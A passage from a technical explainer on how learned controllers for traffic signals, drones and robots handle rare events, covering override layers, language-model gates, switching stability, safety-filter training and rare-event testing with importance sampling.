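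Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% if false alarms were independent. But a dirty lens or a festival can cause false alarms for hours, and waiting for the second alarm takes five seconds. A second check that uses different information is more promising. If GPT-4's rates held for the 10,098 alarms, it would confirm 89% of the real ones (88) and 10% of the false ones (about 1,000), so about 1 in 12 confirmed alarms would be real. However, the system would then miss 12% of ambulances instead of 1%.

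(These calculations take the error rates as known. Measuring a 99% detection rate requires many recorded events, which are scarce when the event is rare.)

False alarms matter less when the immediate response causes little disruption. A hundred false alarms may be acceptable if each one only makes a drone reduce speed while a slower model analyses the scene, but not if each one triggers an emergency landing.

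### Acting before the answer arrives

VLMLight's full round of reasoning takes longer than the five or ten seconds a traffic signal may have between decisions. Driving allows far less time. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

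On the drone computer that Sinha and colleagues used, detecting objects and calculating an embedding took about 0.05 seconds in total. Querying GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet took 3.1 seconds, and querying GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than a metre in 0.05 seconds, 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and about 260 metres in 18.9 seconds.

Their solution was to make the drone plan for the delay.

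1. Ten times a second, the planner calculates a normal path and a recovery path to each available safe place, such as a car park or a field.
2. It requires all the recovery paths to begin with the same *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take.
3. If the fast detector triggers, the drone follows this shared section, usually slowing down, while the language model reasons.
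4. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its task or takes the branch to the chosen place.

If *uⁱ* and *uʲ* are the planned commands for any two recovery paths, step 2 is the constraint

$$u^{i}_{t:t+K}=u^{j}_{t:t+K}.$$

Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone can still reach whichever place the language model chooses if the answer arrives within *K* steps and the model of the drone is correct. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen place every time. A planner that kept recovery paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

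The experiment measured whether the drone reached the chosen place but did not test whether the choice was right. It also allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, while both language models took much longer in the hardware timings. To wait longer, the drone would have to slow down more or hover.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near people or high temperatures, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. The system stores both results, so after an alarm it needs only 0.011 seconds to compare nearby objects with the list of dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a path.

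This can also be more accurate than asking a language model on the spot. On written scenes for autonomous boats, the stored list had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for dangerous and safe scenes) of 97%, compared with 83% for the best language model queried directly. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the figures were 90% and 87%. But these results use the best embedding model for each test, and an engineer has to choose the model before the emergency. The one that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the robot data. The system also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, so it speeds up the response but doesn't solve the problem of recognising the event.

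Boats have more time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) designed a system for vessels supervised from shore by a person who may need more than 20 seconds to take over. After an alert, a vision-language model chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set that the software has already checked for open water, or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override it at any time. In 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds achieved most of the scene understanding of slower models.

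A slow model can also run continuously in the background. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a vision-language model checks a robot for failures while the policy keeps running. The policy never has to wait for the check, but the warning still arrives after the images it is based on.

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar division in its cars, with a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model for complex scenes. Waymo (2026) still described its system this way in August.

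Slower checks can fail when many rare events happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

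The cars already had a rule for dark signals, so the delays came from the extra check. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so they could proceed more decisively. A city with one language-model server for all its junctions would face the same risk in a storm, even if the server easily handled the average number of alarms.

### What retraining still needs

Retraining is an alternative that needs no gate, and the CoinRun experiment supports it. The expert that took over from the original policy was trained with the same algorithm, but on levels where the coin's position varied.

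But retraining doesn't remove the base-rate problem. Suppose engineers give the signal policy an ambulance flag from the detector whose alarms are real 1 time in 102, and a reward that counts an ambulance as ten cars. Switching the signal adds 120 vehicle-seconds of delay and saves an average of 200/102, or about 2, per alarm, so the policy will learn to ignore the flag. This is better for traffic than an override that switches the signal for every alarm, but the ambulance still waits. The policy may do better if it can combine the flag with other evidence, such as cars pulling over.

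Oversampling can undo that caution. If ambulances are present at one in five decisions in the simulator, 96% of the same detector's alarms in the simulator are correct. A policy trained without importance weights would learn to switch whenever the detector raises an alarm. On the street, it would then switch for about a hundred false alarms per ambulance.

Retraining also needs observations that reveal the event, such as recent flow readings that can show that a road is blocked. There is less evidence about faults in the observations. Wibowo and colleagues examined a selection of studies on changed conditions and found none that tested a change in how the policy receives its observations.

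## Whether the override layer and the policy work against each other

Even if the gate recognises every ambulance, the override layer and the policy can interfere with each other. The layer changes the policy's actions but not what the policy has learned, so while an ambulance waits on the side road, the policy keeps proposing green for the main road and the layer has to reject the proposal at every decision. As soon as the layer hands back control, the policy reverses what the layer did.

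Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call this problem *chattering*. The controller keeps issuing commands that would break a limit and the filter keeps blocking them, which makes the system oscillate. One example is the abrupt commands from their unchanged drone policy when it ran with the filter.

### How control starts to alternate

Suppose the gate triggers when an ambulance is standing still on the side road, and the ambulance is sixth in the queue. The signal makes a decision every five seconds, and each phase change begins with three seconds of yellow.

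1. At 0 seconds the ambulance is stationary, so the layer orders green for the side road. After the yellow, the side road has two seconds of green. One car leaves and the queue moves up.
2. At 5 seconds the ambulance is moving, so the gate no longer triggers. The policy orders green for the main road, which gets two seconds of green after another yellow.
3. At 10 seconds the ambulance is stationary again and the layer takes over.

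One road or the other now has a green light for only 2 of every 5 seconds. If one vehicle can leave in two seconds of green, each road releases one vehicle every ten seconds, and the ambulance crosses after 55 seconds instead of the 15 it would have taken if the layer had kept control. If a car arrives on the main road every five seconds, the queue there grows by six cars a minute.

Holding each phase for longer wastes less time. With a yellow of *y* seconds and a change every *T* seconds, green takes up (*T* − *y*)/*T* of the time. For a 3-second yellow, that is 40% when *T* is 5 seconds, 80% at 15 and 90% at 30. Signal controllers normally enforce a minimum green, so a real junction would alternate more slowly than this one. A drone has no such limit and can alternate many times a second.

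*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) calls layers that can switch back and forth freely like this *unlatched*, as opposed to *latched* layers, which wait for a separate release condition.

### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

Alternating between the override layer and the policy can make the system unstable as well as waste time. A controller is *stable* if it brings the system back to its target after a disturbance. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues point out in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching between stable systems can cause instability.

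A small example shows how. Suppose a drone has a position error *p* and a tilt error *t*, and two controllers change them at each step as follows:

$$A:\ (p,t)\to(0,\,2p), \qquad B:\ (p,t)\to(2t,\,0).$$

Controller A removes the position error by tilting the drone too far, and it also removes any existing tilt. Controller B does the same with position and tilt swapped. Either controller alone corrects any error within two steps. For example, if the position error is 1 and the tilt is 0, written (1, 0), A gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if A and B take turns, the errors go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), doubling at every step. This happens because each controller creates the error that the other amplifies, and neither runs for the two consecutive steps needed to remove it.

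Letting each controller act for two steps in a row solves the problem. In general, each switch can add to the error, and the active controller needs time to remove that added error. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) describes this as time for the "energy" injected by a switch to dissipate.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, give a formula for how long that takes when an AI system chooses between controllers. Suppose each controller shrinks a measure of the error at a rate *k*, and each switch can multiply that measure by up to ν. Over a holding time τ, the error changes by a factor of at most νe^(−kτ). This is below 1 when

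$$\tau>\frac{\ln\nu}{k}.$$

With ν = 4 and *k* = 0.1 per second, each controller should keep control for at least 13.9 seconds on average. In a simulation with two stable modes, the formula gave a threshold of 1.30 seconds, but the system became stable at about 1.2 seconds. A slightly lower figure is expected because the formula guarantees stability above the threshold but does not imply instability below it.

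Delay makes the required time longer. If the system acts on information that is δ seconds old, the formula becomes

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\nu}{k-c\,\delta},$$

where *c* measures how sensitive the system is to delay. With *c* = 0.005 in the same example, a language model that takes 10 seconds to answer doubles the holding time to 27.7 seconds. At 20 seconds the denominator reaches zero, and the formula no longer guarantees stability for any holding time.

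These results apply only if someone can find a suitable measure of error and work out its rates. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that this may be hard when a language model makes the decisions. It is also hard for a neural signal policy, so engineers would probably have to choose the holding time by simulation.

### When to take control and when to return it

A fixed minimum holding time is the simplest remedy, but it can keep the wrong controller in charge. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, warn that in some nonlinear systems the error can grow without limit before the time is up. For linear systems, they proved that it is enough for switching to be slow on average. The number of switches in any period of length *T* must be at most

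$$N_0+\frac{T}{\tau}.$$

With N₀ = 3 and τ = 30 seconds, a controller may switch up to 23 times in ten minutes, and a few of those switches can come close together. This would let the layer respond to a second ambulance soon after the first.

A safety layer should also apply the holding time only when it returns control to the policy. If the car heading for the wall needs to brake now, the layer can't wait 15 seconds just because the policy has recently taken over.

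Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking and returning control, which engineers call *hysteresis*. Suppose a layer takes over when the side road has ten waiting cars. If it returns control at nine, one departure ends the takeover and one arrival can start another. If it returns control at three, seven cars have to leave first. At one car every two seconds, that takes at least 14 seconds, so the gap between the thresholds sets a minimum holding time. Eslami and Yu proved that, in general, this minimum is the gap divided by the fastest rate at which the measurement can change.

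Even with hysteresis, the override layer may return control in a state the policy can't handle. Suppose the layer has held the main road on red for 30 seconds and 12 cars are waiting there. If the policy kept queues to eight cars or fewer during training, its response to 12 is unknown. A full lane with no recent flow could also produce inputs similar to those from a blocked road, and a policy that has learned to avoid blocked roads might keep the main road on red.

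The return of control therefore needs a test of its own. In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup controller keeps control forever once it has taken over. That rules out alternation but also gives up the trained policy's performance after a single mistake. They propose two conditions for returning control:

- A simulation of the next *T* steps, starting from the current state with the policy in charge, does not trigger another takeover.
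- The current state is more than a set distance from any state that would trigger a takeover.

Both conditions require more than the absence of danger. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar rule for drones. Its override layer takes over before the drone can leave a safe region and returns control only when the drone is in a smaller, "safer" region inside the first.

At the junction, the simulation would start from the 12 waiting cars and run the frozen policy for the next minute. The layer would return control if the ambulance had gone and the simulated queue cleared normally. This test would catch a policy that mistook the queue for a blockage. It would not catch an error in the simulator, but the layer could take over again if the real queue kept growing.

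### When a filter need not reduce performance

These remedies limit the conflict but do not train the policy to account for the layer. Training the policy with the layer in place can reduce the conflict further. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfect filter, which keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and leaves safe actions unchanged, need not reduce performance if the policy trains with it.

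Their theorem is about a *filtered decision process*, which is the original task with the filter built into the environment. If the policy proposes action *a* in state *s* and the filter turns it into φ(s, a), both the reward and the next state are the ones that follow from φ(s, a):

$$r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big), \qquad P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big).$$

The theorem makes three claims, provided that training starts in a safe state:

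1. The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter in the original task comes within ε of the best *safe* policy's return.

The first claim follows because every action carried out leads to another safe state. The second follows because the filtered process is itself a Markov decision process with fixed rules, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it.

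The third follows because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so a policy in the filtered process has the same choices as a safe policy in the original task.

Suppose the car approaching the wall can accelerate, coast or brake. Coasting earns a reward of 7 and braking earns 4. Accelerating would earn 10 because the reward ignores the wall, but it is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with braking. When the policy trains with the filter, proposing to accelerate therefore earns only 4, and the policy learns to coast, which is the best safe choice.

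### What the theorem leaves out

A frozen policy trained without the filter would still propose accelerating. The filter would make it brake, and the policy would earn 4 when 7 was available. The filter is perfect in this example, so a better filter in Oh and colleagues' sense would not necessarily help. The theorem doesn't cover this design, where engineers add a filter to a finished policy.

The theorem also concerns avoiding failure, which is a different aim from giving an ambulance priority. If engineers define failure as an ambulance waiting more than 15 seconds, but the reward still counts the ambulance as one car, the best policy under the filter will hold it for nearly 15 seconds whenever the main road is busy. That policy is optimal in the theorem's sense because no other policy that respects the limit has a higher return.

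Tightening the limit to 5 seconds would not work if pedestrians need 10 seconds to finish crossing. An ambulance that arrived while the main road was green would then put the junction outside the safe set, where the theorem doesn't apply. To get ambulances through as quickly as traffic allows, engineers have to change the reward or use a layer that does more than prevent failures.

The proof also assumes that the filter and the environment stay the same. If a city changes its 15-second rule to 20 seconds, the old policy may no longer be the best one, because it was optimised for a different filtered process.

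### FAITH: training through the filter

FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this theorem to systems where no perfect filter is available. It trains four networks:

1. A safety critic estimates the worst violation that will follow if the robot takes a given action now and then acts as safely as it can.
2. A backup network learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate.
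3. The filter learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate within the limit.
4. The task policy proposes actions, the filter corrects them, and the policy learns from the task reward that the corrected actions earn.

The task reward has no term for the safety limit. If the filter stops the robot because of an action the policy proposed, the robot makes less progress and the policy receives less reward, which is enough for the policy to learn a better route.

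When no safe action exists, the filter searches for the action with the smallest predicted violation. In the humanoid experiments, a violation occurred when part of the robot entered the space around a person. The robot learned to respond to a hard push by falling away from the person instead of trying to keep its balance.

The best evidence for training through the filter comes from removing that part of the method. In a simulated driving task, the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. In a simpler task, where the reward favored moving a point outside its permitted range, the best possible return was −219.4. FAITH scored −220.6 with training through the filter and −230.5 without it. These are averages over only three training runs, but the drop in return in the driving task is large compared with the variation between runs.

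The humanoid results are less one-sided. Zhang and colleagues also tested a walking policy trained without any safety terms, filtering its speed commands with a simplified model of the robot. The table gives the results for walking near a protected area, with counts of unsafe episodes calculated from the published percentages.

| Controller | Unsafe episodes out of 4,096 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
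| Walking policy, no filter | 804 | 2,428 |
| Same policy, cautious filter | 2 | 2,182 |
| Same policy, looser filter | 12 | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 |

Only FAITH had a return above 2,300 with just two unsafe episodes. But with the looser filter, the unchanged policy earned almost the same return with only ten more unsafe episodes. An engineer with an expensive, well-tested policy might reasonably accept that difference. The two filters also work differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training the policy with its filter.

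#### Why the policy may still propose unsafe actions

A policy trained through a filter learns to earn a high return with the filter's help, but it may still propose unsafe actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* explains that the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so a slightly unsafe proposal has the same result as a very unsafe one. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the training data contains few examples of how to get out of one. Both effects help explain the very high collision rate in that study when the researchers removed the filter.

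Phan and colleagues tested a way to stop a policy from proposing unsafe actions. They used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pendulum. In one version, the software replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup controller's action and trained on the replacement. In the other, it trained on the rejected action with a large penalty, then ended the attempt safely.

In tests of each controller from 1,000 starting positions, those trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with the penalty never did. The penalty largely removes the conflict between the policy and the override layer, but it puts a safety term back into the reward, which FAITH was designed to avoid.

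If the deployed system will always use the filter, it is simpler to train the policy with that same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this for competing robots, so that each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### Conflict inside one reward and between two components

Putting every aim into one reward removes the separate override layer, but the aims still compete. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the task and safety terms favour different actions, they push the policy's parameters in opposite directions during training. Methods that automatically adjust the safety term's weight can be unstable. In the moving-point task, one such method gave very different results across training runs.

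The outcome of that competition is then hard to inspect. Suppose a policy trained to count an ambulance as ten cars keeps an ambulance waiting. That may be the right choice under the reward, because 30 cars would lose ten seconds each to save the ambulance 20. Or the policy may have trained on too few ambulances to learn their weight properly. The red light looks the same in both cases, and engineers can't tell from the network how well the policy learned the factor of ten written in the reward function.

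When the override layer is separate from the policy, each disagreement between them is logged. An entry can show that the policy proposed the main road, the layer chose the side road, and the override lasted 25 seconds. A city can count these events, estimate the delay they caused and change the layer's rule without retraining the policy. However, the log shows only disagreements, so it misses cases where the policy and the layer make the same mistake.

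A separate layer has the weakness that nobody has optimised the layer and the policy together. Suppose the side road has green and an ambulance is five seconds away on it. The policy can't detect the ambulance, so it switches the green to the main road. After three seconds of yellow and two of green, the ambulance arrives and the layer orders another three seconds of yellow. The junction spends six of those eight seconds on yellow, and the ambulance has to wait. A policy with the ambulance in both its inputs and its reward could have left the side road green.

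FAITH is a compromise between these designs. The filter remains a separate component that engineers can monitor, and the policy adapts to it. But FAITH removes only one conflict from the reward. The humanoid's reward still combines terms for following speed commands, avoiding foot slip and limiting contact forces, with extra weight on the head and hands, and someone has to choose those weights.

### Two ambulances on crossing roads

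An override layer's own rules can also conflict. The rule "give an ambulance green" is sufficient only when there is one ambulance, or when all the ambulances are on roads that can have green at the same time.

Suppose ambulance A is ninth in the queue on the main road, which has a green light, and ambulance B is first in the queue on the side road. One vehicle can leave every two seconds, each light change takes three seconds of yellow, and the override layer can change the light at any moment.

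| Order | A crosses after | B crosses after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 18 s | 23 s | 41 s |
| B first | 26 s | 5 s | 31 s |

A rule that serves the first ambulance detected might choose A. A rule that minimises the total time would choose B, because that saves B 18 seconds and delays A by only 8. But if A is carrying someone in cardiac arrest and B's patient has a broken wrist, most people would want A to go first. A should go first if a second of its time is worth more than 2.25 times a second of B's, so the override layer needs a weight, just as the reward did.

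Without a rule for two ambulances on conflicting roads, the override layer can keep switching the green back and forth between them. Suppose both ambulances are ninth in their queues, and the layer gives green to whichever one is standing still. If it switches every five seconds, each road gets two seconds of green in every ten, and the ambulances cross after 85 and 90 seconds. If the layer served one queue and then the other, they would cross after 18 and 39 seconds.

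Ranking trains above ambulances doesn't settle which of two ambulances should go first, because both have the same rank. A language model could consider the patients' conditions if a dispatcher supplied them, but the city would still have to decide how much delay to one patient is acceptable to save time for another.

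## How to test a policy's handling of events that seldom occur

Two ambulances may not meet at a given junction for years, so a city can't wait for real traffic to test how its controller handles that event. Engineers can stage it in a simulator as often as they like, but a simulated test can still be biased towards one controller, and it won't include events that nobody thought of.

### Giving every controller the same test

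At the junction, a fair comparison needs at least five controllers:

- the frozen policy alone
- the frozen policy with the override layer
- the frozen policy with a simple pre-emption rule that uses the layer's detector
- a policy trained with an ambulance term in its reward
- a policy with the same new reward and extra practice on ambulances

Both trained policies should receive the output of the override layer's detector as an input, including its errors. Otherwise only the override layer has information about the ambulance, and the detector alone may explain any difference between the controllers. Giving the trained policies a perfect ambulance flag from the simulator would bias the test in their favor.

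He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They trained a specialist policy on situations where a robot was likely to fail, then used a gate to choose between the specialist and the frozen original policy. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the original policy on randomly chosen situations. The table gives failure rates on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

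| Controller | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 14.4% |
| Randomly fine-tuned policy | 20.7% |
| Randomly fine-tuned policy, with gate | 14.0% |
| Specialist | 16.3% |
| Specialist, with gate | 13.3% |

The gated specialist beats its rival by 7.4 percentage points when the rival has no gate, but by only 0.7 points when the rival has one too. The gates used 437 numbers describing the simulated scene that the policies did not have. The comparison between the two gated systems is still fair, but the frozen policy is at a disadvantage. A real robot would have to estimate those numbers from its cameras.

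All five controllers at the junction should also face the same traffic. Testers need to fix the simulator's random seed and tie each random choice to a particular vehicle, so that the same cars and ambulances arrive at the same times in every run. If the simulator instead draws random numbers in the order that events happen, one changed light can alter every later arrival.

Testing two policies on the same episodes makes small differences between them easier to detect. In 1,000 robot episodes run by He and colleagues, the frozen policy failed 144 times and the gated specialist 133 times. If each had run on a separate set of episodes, this gap of 11 would mean little, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 15. But both ran on the same episodes, and only 27 outcomes differed: the specialist repaired 19 failures and caused eight new ones. If each change were equally likely to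 go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This evidence is borderline, but much stronger than the totals alone would provide.

Matched runs also reveal new failures, even when the total number falls. In about 120,000 simulated runs of a four-legged robot, with difficult terrain made more common, the gated system prevented 681 failures and caused 335 others. An engineer would want to examine those 335 before installing the system.

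Even with matching, two policies trained in the same way can behave differently by chance, so testers should train each policy several times and report how much the results vary.

### What to measure

A test should report performance during rare events separately from ordinary performance, because an overall average would hide most of the benefit of handling those events better. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, cutting its wait from 60 seconds to zero lowers the average wait for all vehicles by only 0.06 seconds.

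Several further measures help to explain a good or bad result.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Share of decisions at which the layer takes over |
| Change rate | Share of decisions at which the final action differs from the policy's proposal |
| Missed events | Share of events for which the gate does not trigger in time to help |
| False alarms | Share of ordinary decisions at which the gate triggers |
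| Response delay | Time from the start of the event to the first changed action |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the event until traffic returns to normal |

An override layer can intervene much more often than it changes the policy's action. ASK, for example, consulted one of its language models at up to 57% of steps without ever changing a move.

To measure recovery time, testers must define "normal". With matched traffic, they can run the same hour again without the ambulance and count the seconds until the queues in the two runs differ by no more than one car. This also captures any harm the controller does after the ambulance has gone.

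A retrained policy has no gate, so it has no intervention rate to measure. Testers can instead feed recorded traffic to the old and new policies and count how often the two choose different phases. Many differences in ordinary traffic would suggest that training on ambulances has changed more than intended.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller handles 200 simulated ambulances without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

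$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy handles 200 ambulance events without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%, or one failure in 67 events. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 events without a failure, or about 4,700 events if one failure occurs.

If an ambulance is present at 1 in 10,000 decisions, a test needs about 30 million decisions to include 3,000 with an ambulance present. At one decision every five seconds, that would take almost five years at one junction. A simulator avoids most of the wait by starting each run just before an ambulance arrives, but the city still needs real traffic records to learn how often ambulances come.

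The events must also be independent. Two hundred ambulances in the same simulated rush hour meet similar queues, so they provide less evidence than 200 ambulances at different times. VLMLight's ten-minute tests were far too short on both counts.

### Making failures more common in the simulator

Even with an ambulance in every run, failures may be too rare to count. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability μ with a typical relative error of ε:

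$$N>\frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a failure rate of one in a billion and an error of 10%, that is about 100 billion runs.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number. It uses the same weights that correct for oversampling in training, but applies them to a finished controller. If *p(x)* is the natural probability of a set of conditions *x*, and *q(x)* its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

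$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in run } i],$$

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a fault blinds the layer's camera during 1 in 10,000 ambulance arrivals, and the testers raise this rate to one in two. They run 1,000 arrivals, and the layer fails in 100 of the 500 with the fault. Each failure is weighted by the fault's real probability divided by its test probability, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure in 50,000 arrivals. Its typical error is just under 10%. Plain sampling would need more than 5 million runs to be as accurate.

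That precision applies only to failures the testers expected. The other 500 runs each have a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would make the estimate about 100 times higher. Seeing no failures in those 500 runs rules out only failure rates above 0.6% when the camera works. The test measures how much the camera fault contributes, but it provides little information about failures with other causes.

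Uneven weights also reduce how much each run is worth. A common guide is the *effective sample size*,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i W_i)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

where Wᵢ is the weight of run *i*. When He and colleagues tested a real robot arm on 50 weighted trials, the effective sample size was 12.44. The estimated failure rate was 3.7% for their system and 8.5% for the gated rival, but the 95% intervals ran from 1.3% to 6.6% and from 4.6% to 13.1%.

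The problem gets worse when conditions change at every step, as with sensor noise. A run's weight is then the product of the ratios from all its steps, so a long run can have an extremely large or small weight.

#### Letting the software search for failures

The best choice of *q* would sample only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Nobody can build it in advance, because that would require knowing where all the failures are. Adaptive methods approach it in stages. The *cross-entropy method*, for example, works as follows:

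1. Run the controller under randomly chosen conditions.
2. Keep the runs that came closest to failure, such as the 10% with the longest ambulance waits.
3. Adjust *q* to make conditions like those more likely, and repeat.
4. Use the weights to convert the results into a natural failure rate.

Early versions of accelerated sampling for trained policies needed far less simulation than plain sampling on small problems. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that failed in about 0.4% of its attempts to cross a grid. Plain sampling took 19,306 episodes to reach a stable estimate, and the accelerated method took 552, about 35 times fewer. Because its episodes were longer, the accelerated method reduced the number of simulated steps only about ninefold.

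Corso and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that would topple a balanced pendulum. Without the search, the pendulum fell about once in 40,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling's estimate of how often it fell was off by 99% on average, while their best method's was off by 11%. In a second version of the task, a search with one sampling distribution tended to find only falls to one side, and its estimate was about half the true rate. Using two distributions reduced the average error to 10%.

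Missing a kind of failure is especially dangerous because it makes a controller look safer than it is. To avoid this, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses several distributions that spread over separate failure regions. In its tests, two other methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow as failures became rarer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds for a limited number of samples.

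Researchers have since begun testing commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested an autonomous truck's driving software as another vehicle cut in front of the truck, adding noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand ordinary simulations produced no collisions. After 1,000 training runs each, one search method found collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs and the other in 3.1%.

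The method with the higher percentage tended to repeat one pattern of failure, using much less likely noise, while the other found more varied and more plausible collisions. The higher percentage therefore does not necessarily make it the better method. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on a road, because Warner and colleagues did not convert them to natural rates. The methods are most useful for finding faults to repair. In five of the nine collisions that the second method found, the truck could still have braked in time.

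A reasoning layer needs similar tests, because a language model can be right almost always and still fail predictably on certain inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, about 82% of a model's errors occurred when one fraction was 2/7. By concentrating on inputs like this, they reached the same precision with up to 156 times fewer model runs. Testers could vary the queue lengths and road names in a junction's description in the same way, although they would first have to decide which phase counts as correct.

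A language model may also give different answers to the same description. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often such random variation leads to a rare bad outcome. They alter the model's weights to make the outcome more common, then correct the estimate for this change. For outcomes rarer than one in 10 million, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

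### Events that nobody put in the simulator

Importance sampling corrects how often a simulated event occurs, but it can't add an event that the simulator lacks. If the simulator doesn't model burst pipes, none will occur in any run, however the testers weight the runs. The truck tests varied the perceived position of one vehicle, so they could not have shown how the truck would respond to a load lying in its lane.

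Testers can get some evidence about unforeseen events by withholding whole types of event from the designers:

1. A separate team lists, say, 12 types of event and keeps four of them secret.
2. The designers use only the other eight to choose the prompts, reward terms, training traffic and gate thresholds.
3. They freeze the whole system.
4. The testers run each secret type under many traffic conditions and report the results for each type separately.

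After that, the four types are no longer secret, and the next version needs new ones. The types also have to differ substantially from the events the system was built for, because withholding fire engines from a system built for ambulances would test very little.

For a reasoning layer, withholding an event means leaving it out of the prompt, the examples and any database. The language model's training data probably covered burst pipes, which is acceptable because supporters of reasoning layers are relying on that general knowledge. ReasonLight's tests fell short of this standard because the prompt had guidelines for both "unseen" events. The first-encounter tests of Virtual Traffic Police came closer because the database had no report of an ambulance or a slow pedestrian.

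A few secret event types can't support a strong conclusion. If a system handles all four, the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of event types it would fail. Running each type 1,000 times doesn't lower the bound, because there are still only four types. The system would have to handle 29 types without a failure to bring the bound below 10%, and even that assumes the testers' list resembles what will happen on the road.

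Retraining on one kind of exception may not help with others. He and colleagues trained small networks to sort points into two classes, with ten small regions that broke the general rule. Networks that practised on only one of these regions scored 45.4% on the other nine, slightly worse than guessing. Networks that practised on all ten scored 77.2% on those nine, but their accuracy on ordinary points was 70.8%, compared with 92.4%, because they had seen fewer kinds of ordinary point. This is close to a worst case because the regions had no common pattern, whereas real events often have more in common.

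### Whether the change is worth making

A city has to weigh the help during rare events against the cost on ordinary days. Compared with leaving the frozen policy alone, the net benefit of an override layer per decision is

$$B=p\,d\,b-(1-p)\,f\,c.$$

As before, *p* is the event's frequency, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The benefit of responding to a real event is *b*, and the loss from a false alarm is *c*. A missed event adds nothing, because the policy then does what it would have done anyway.

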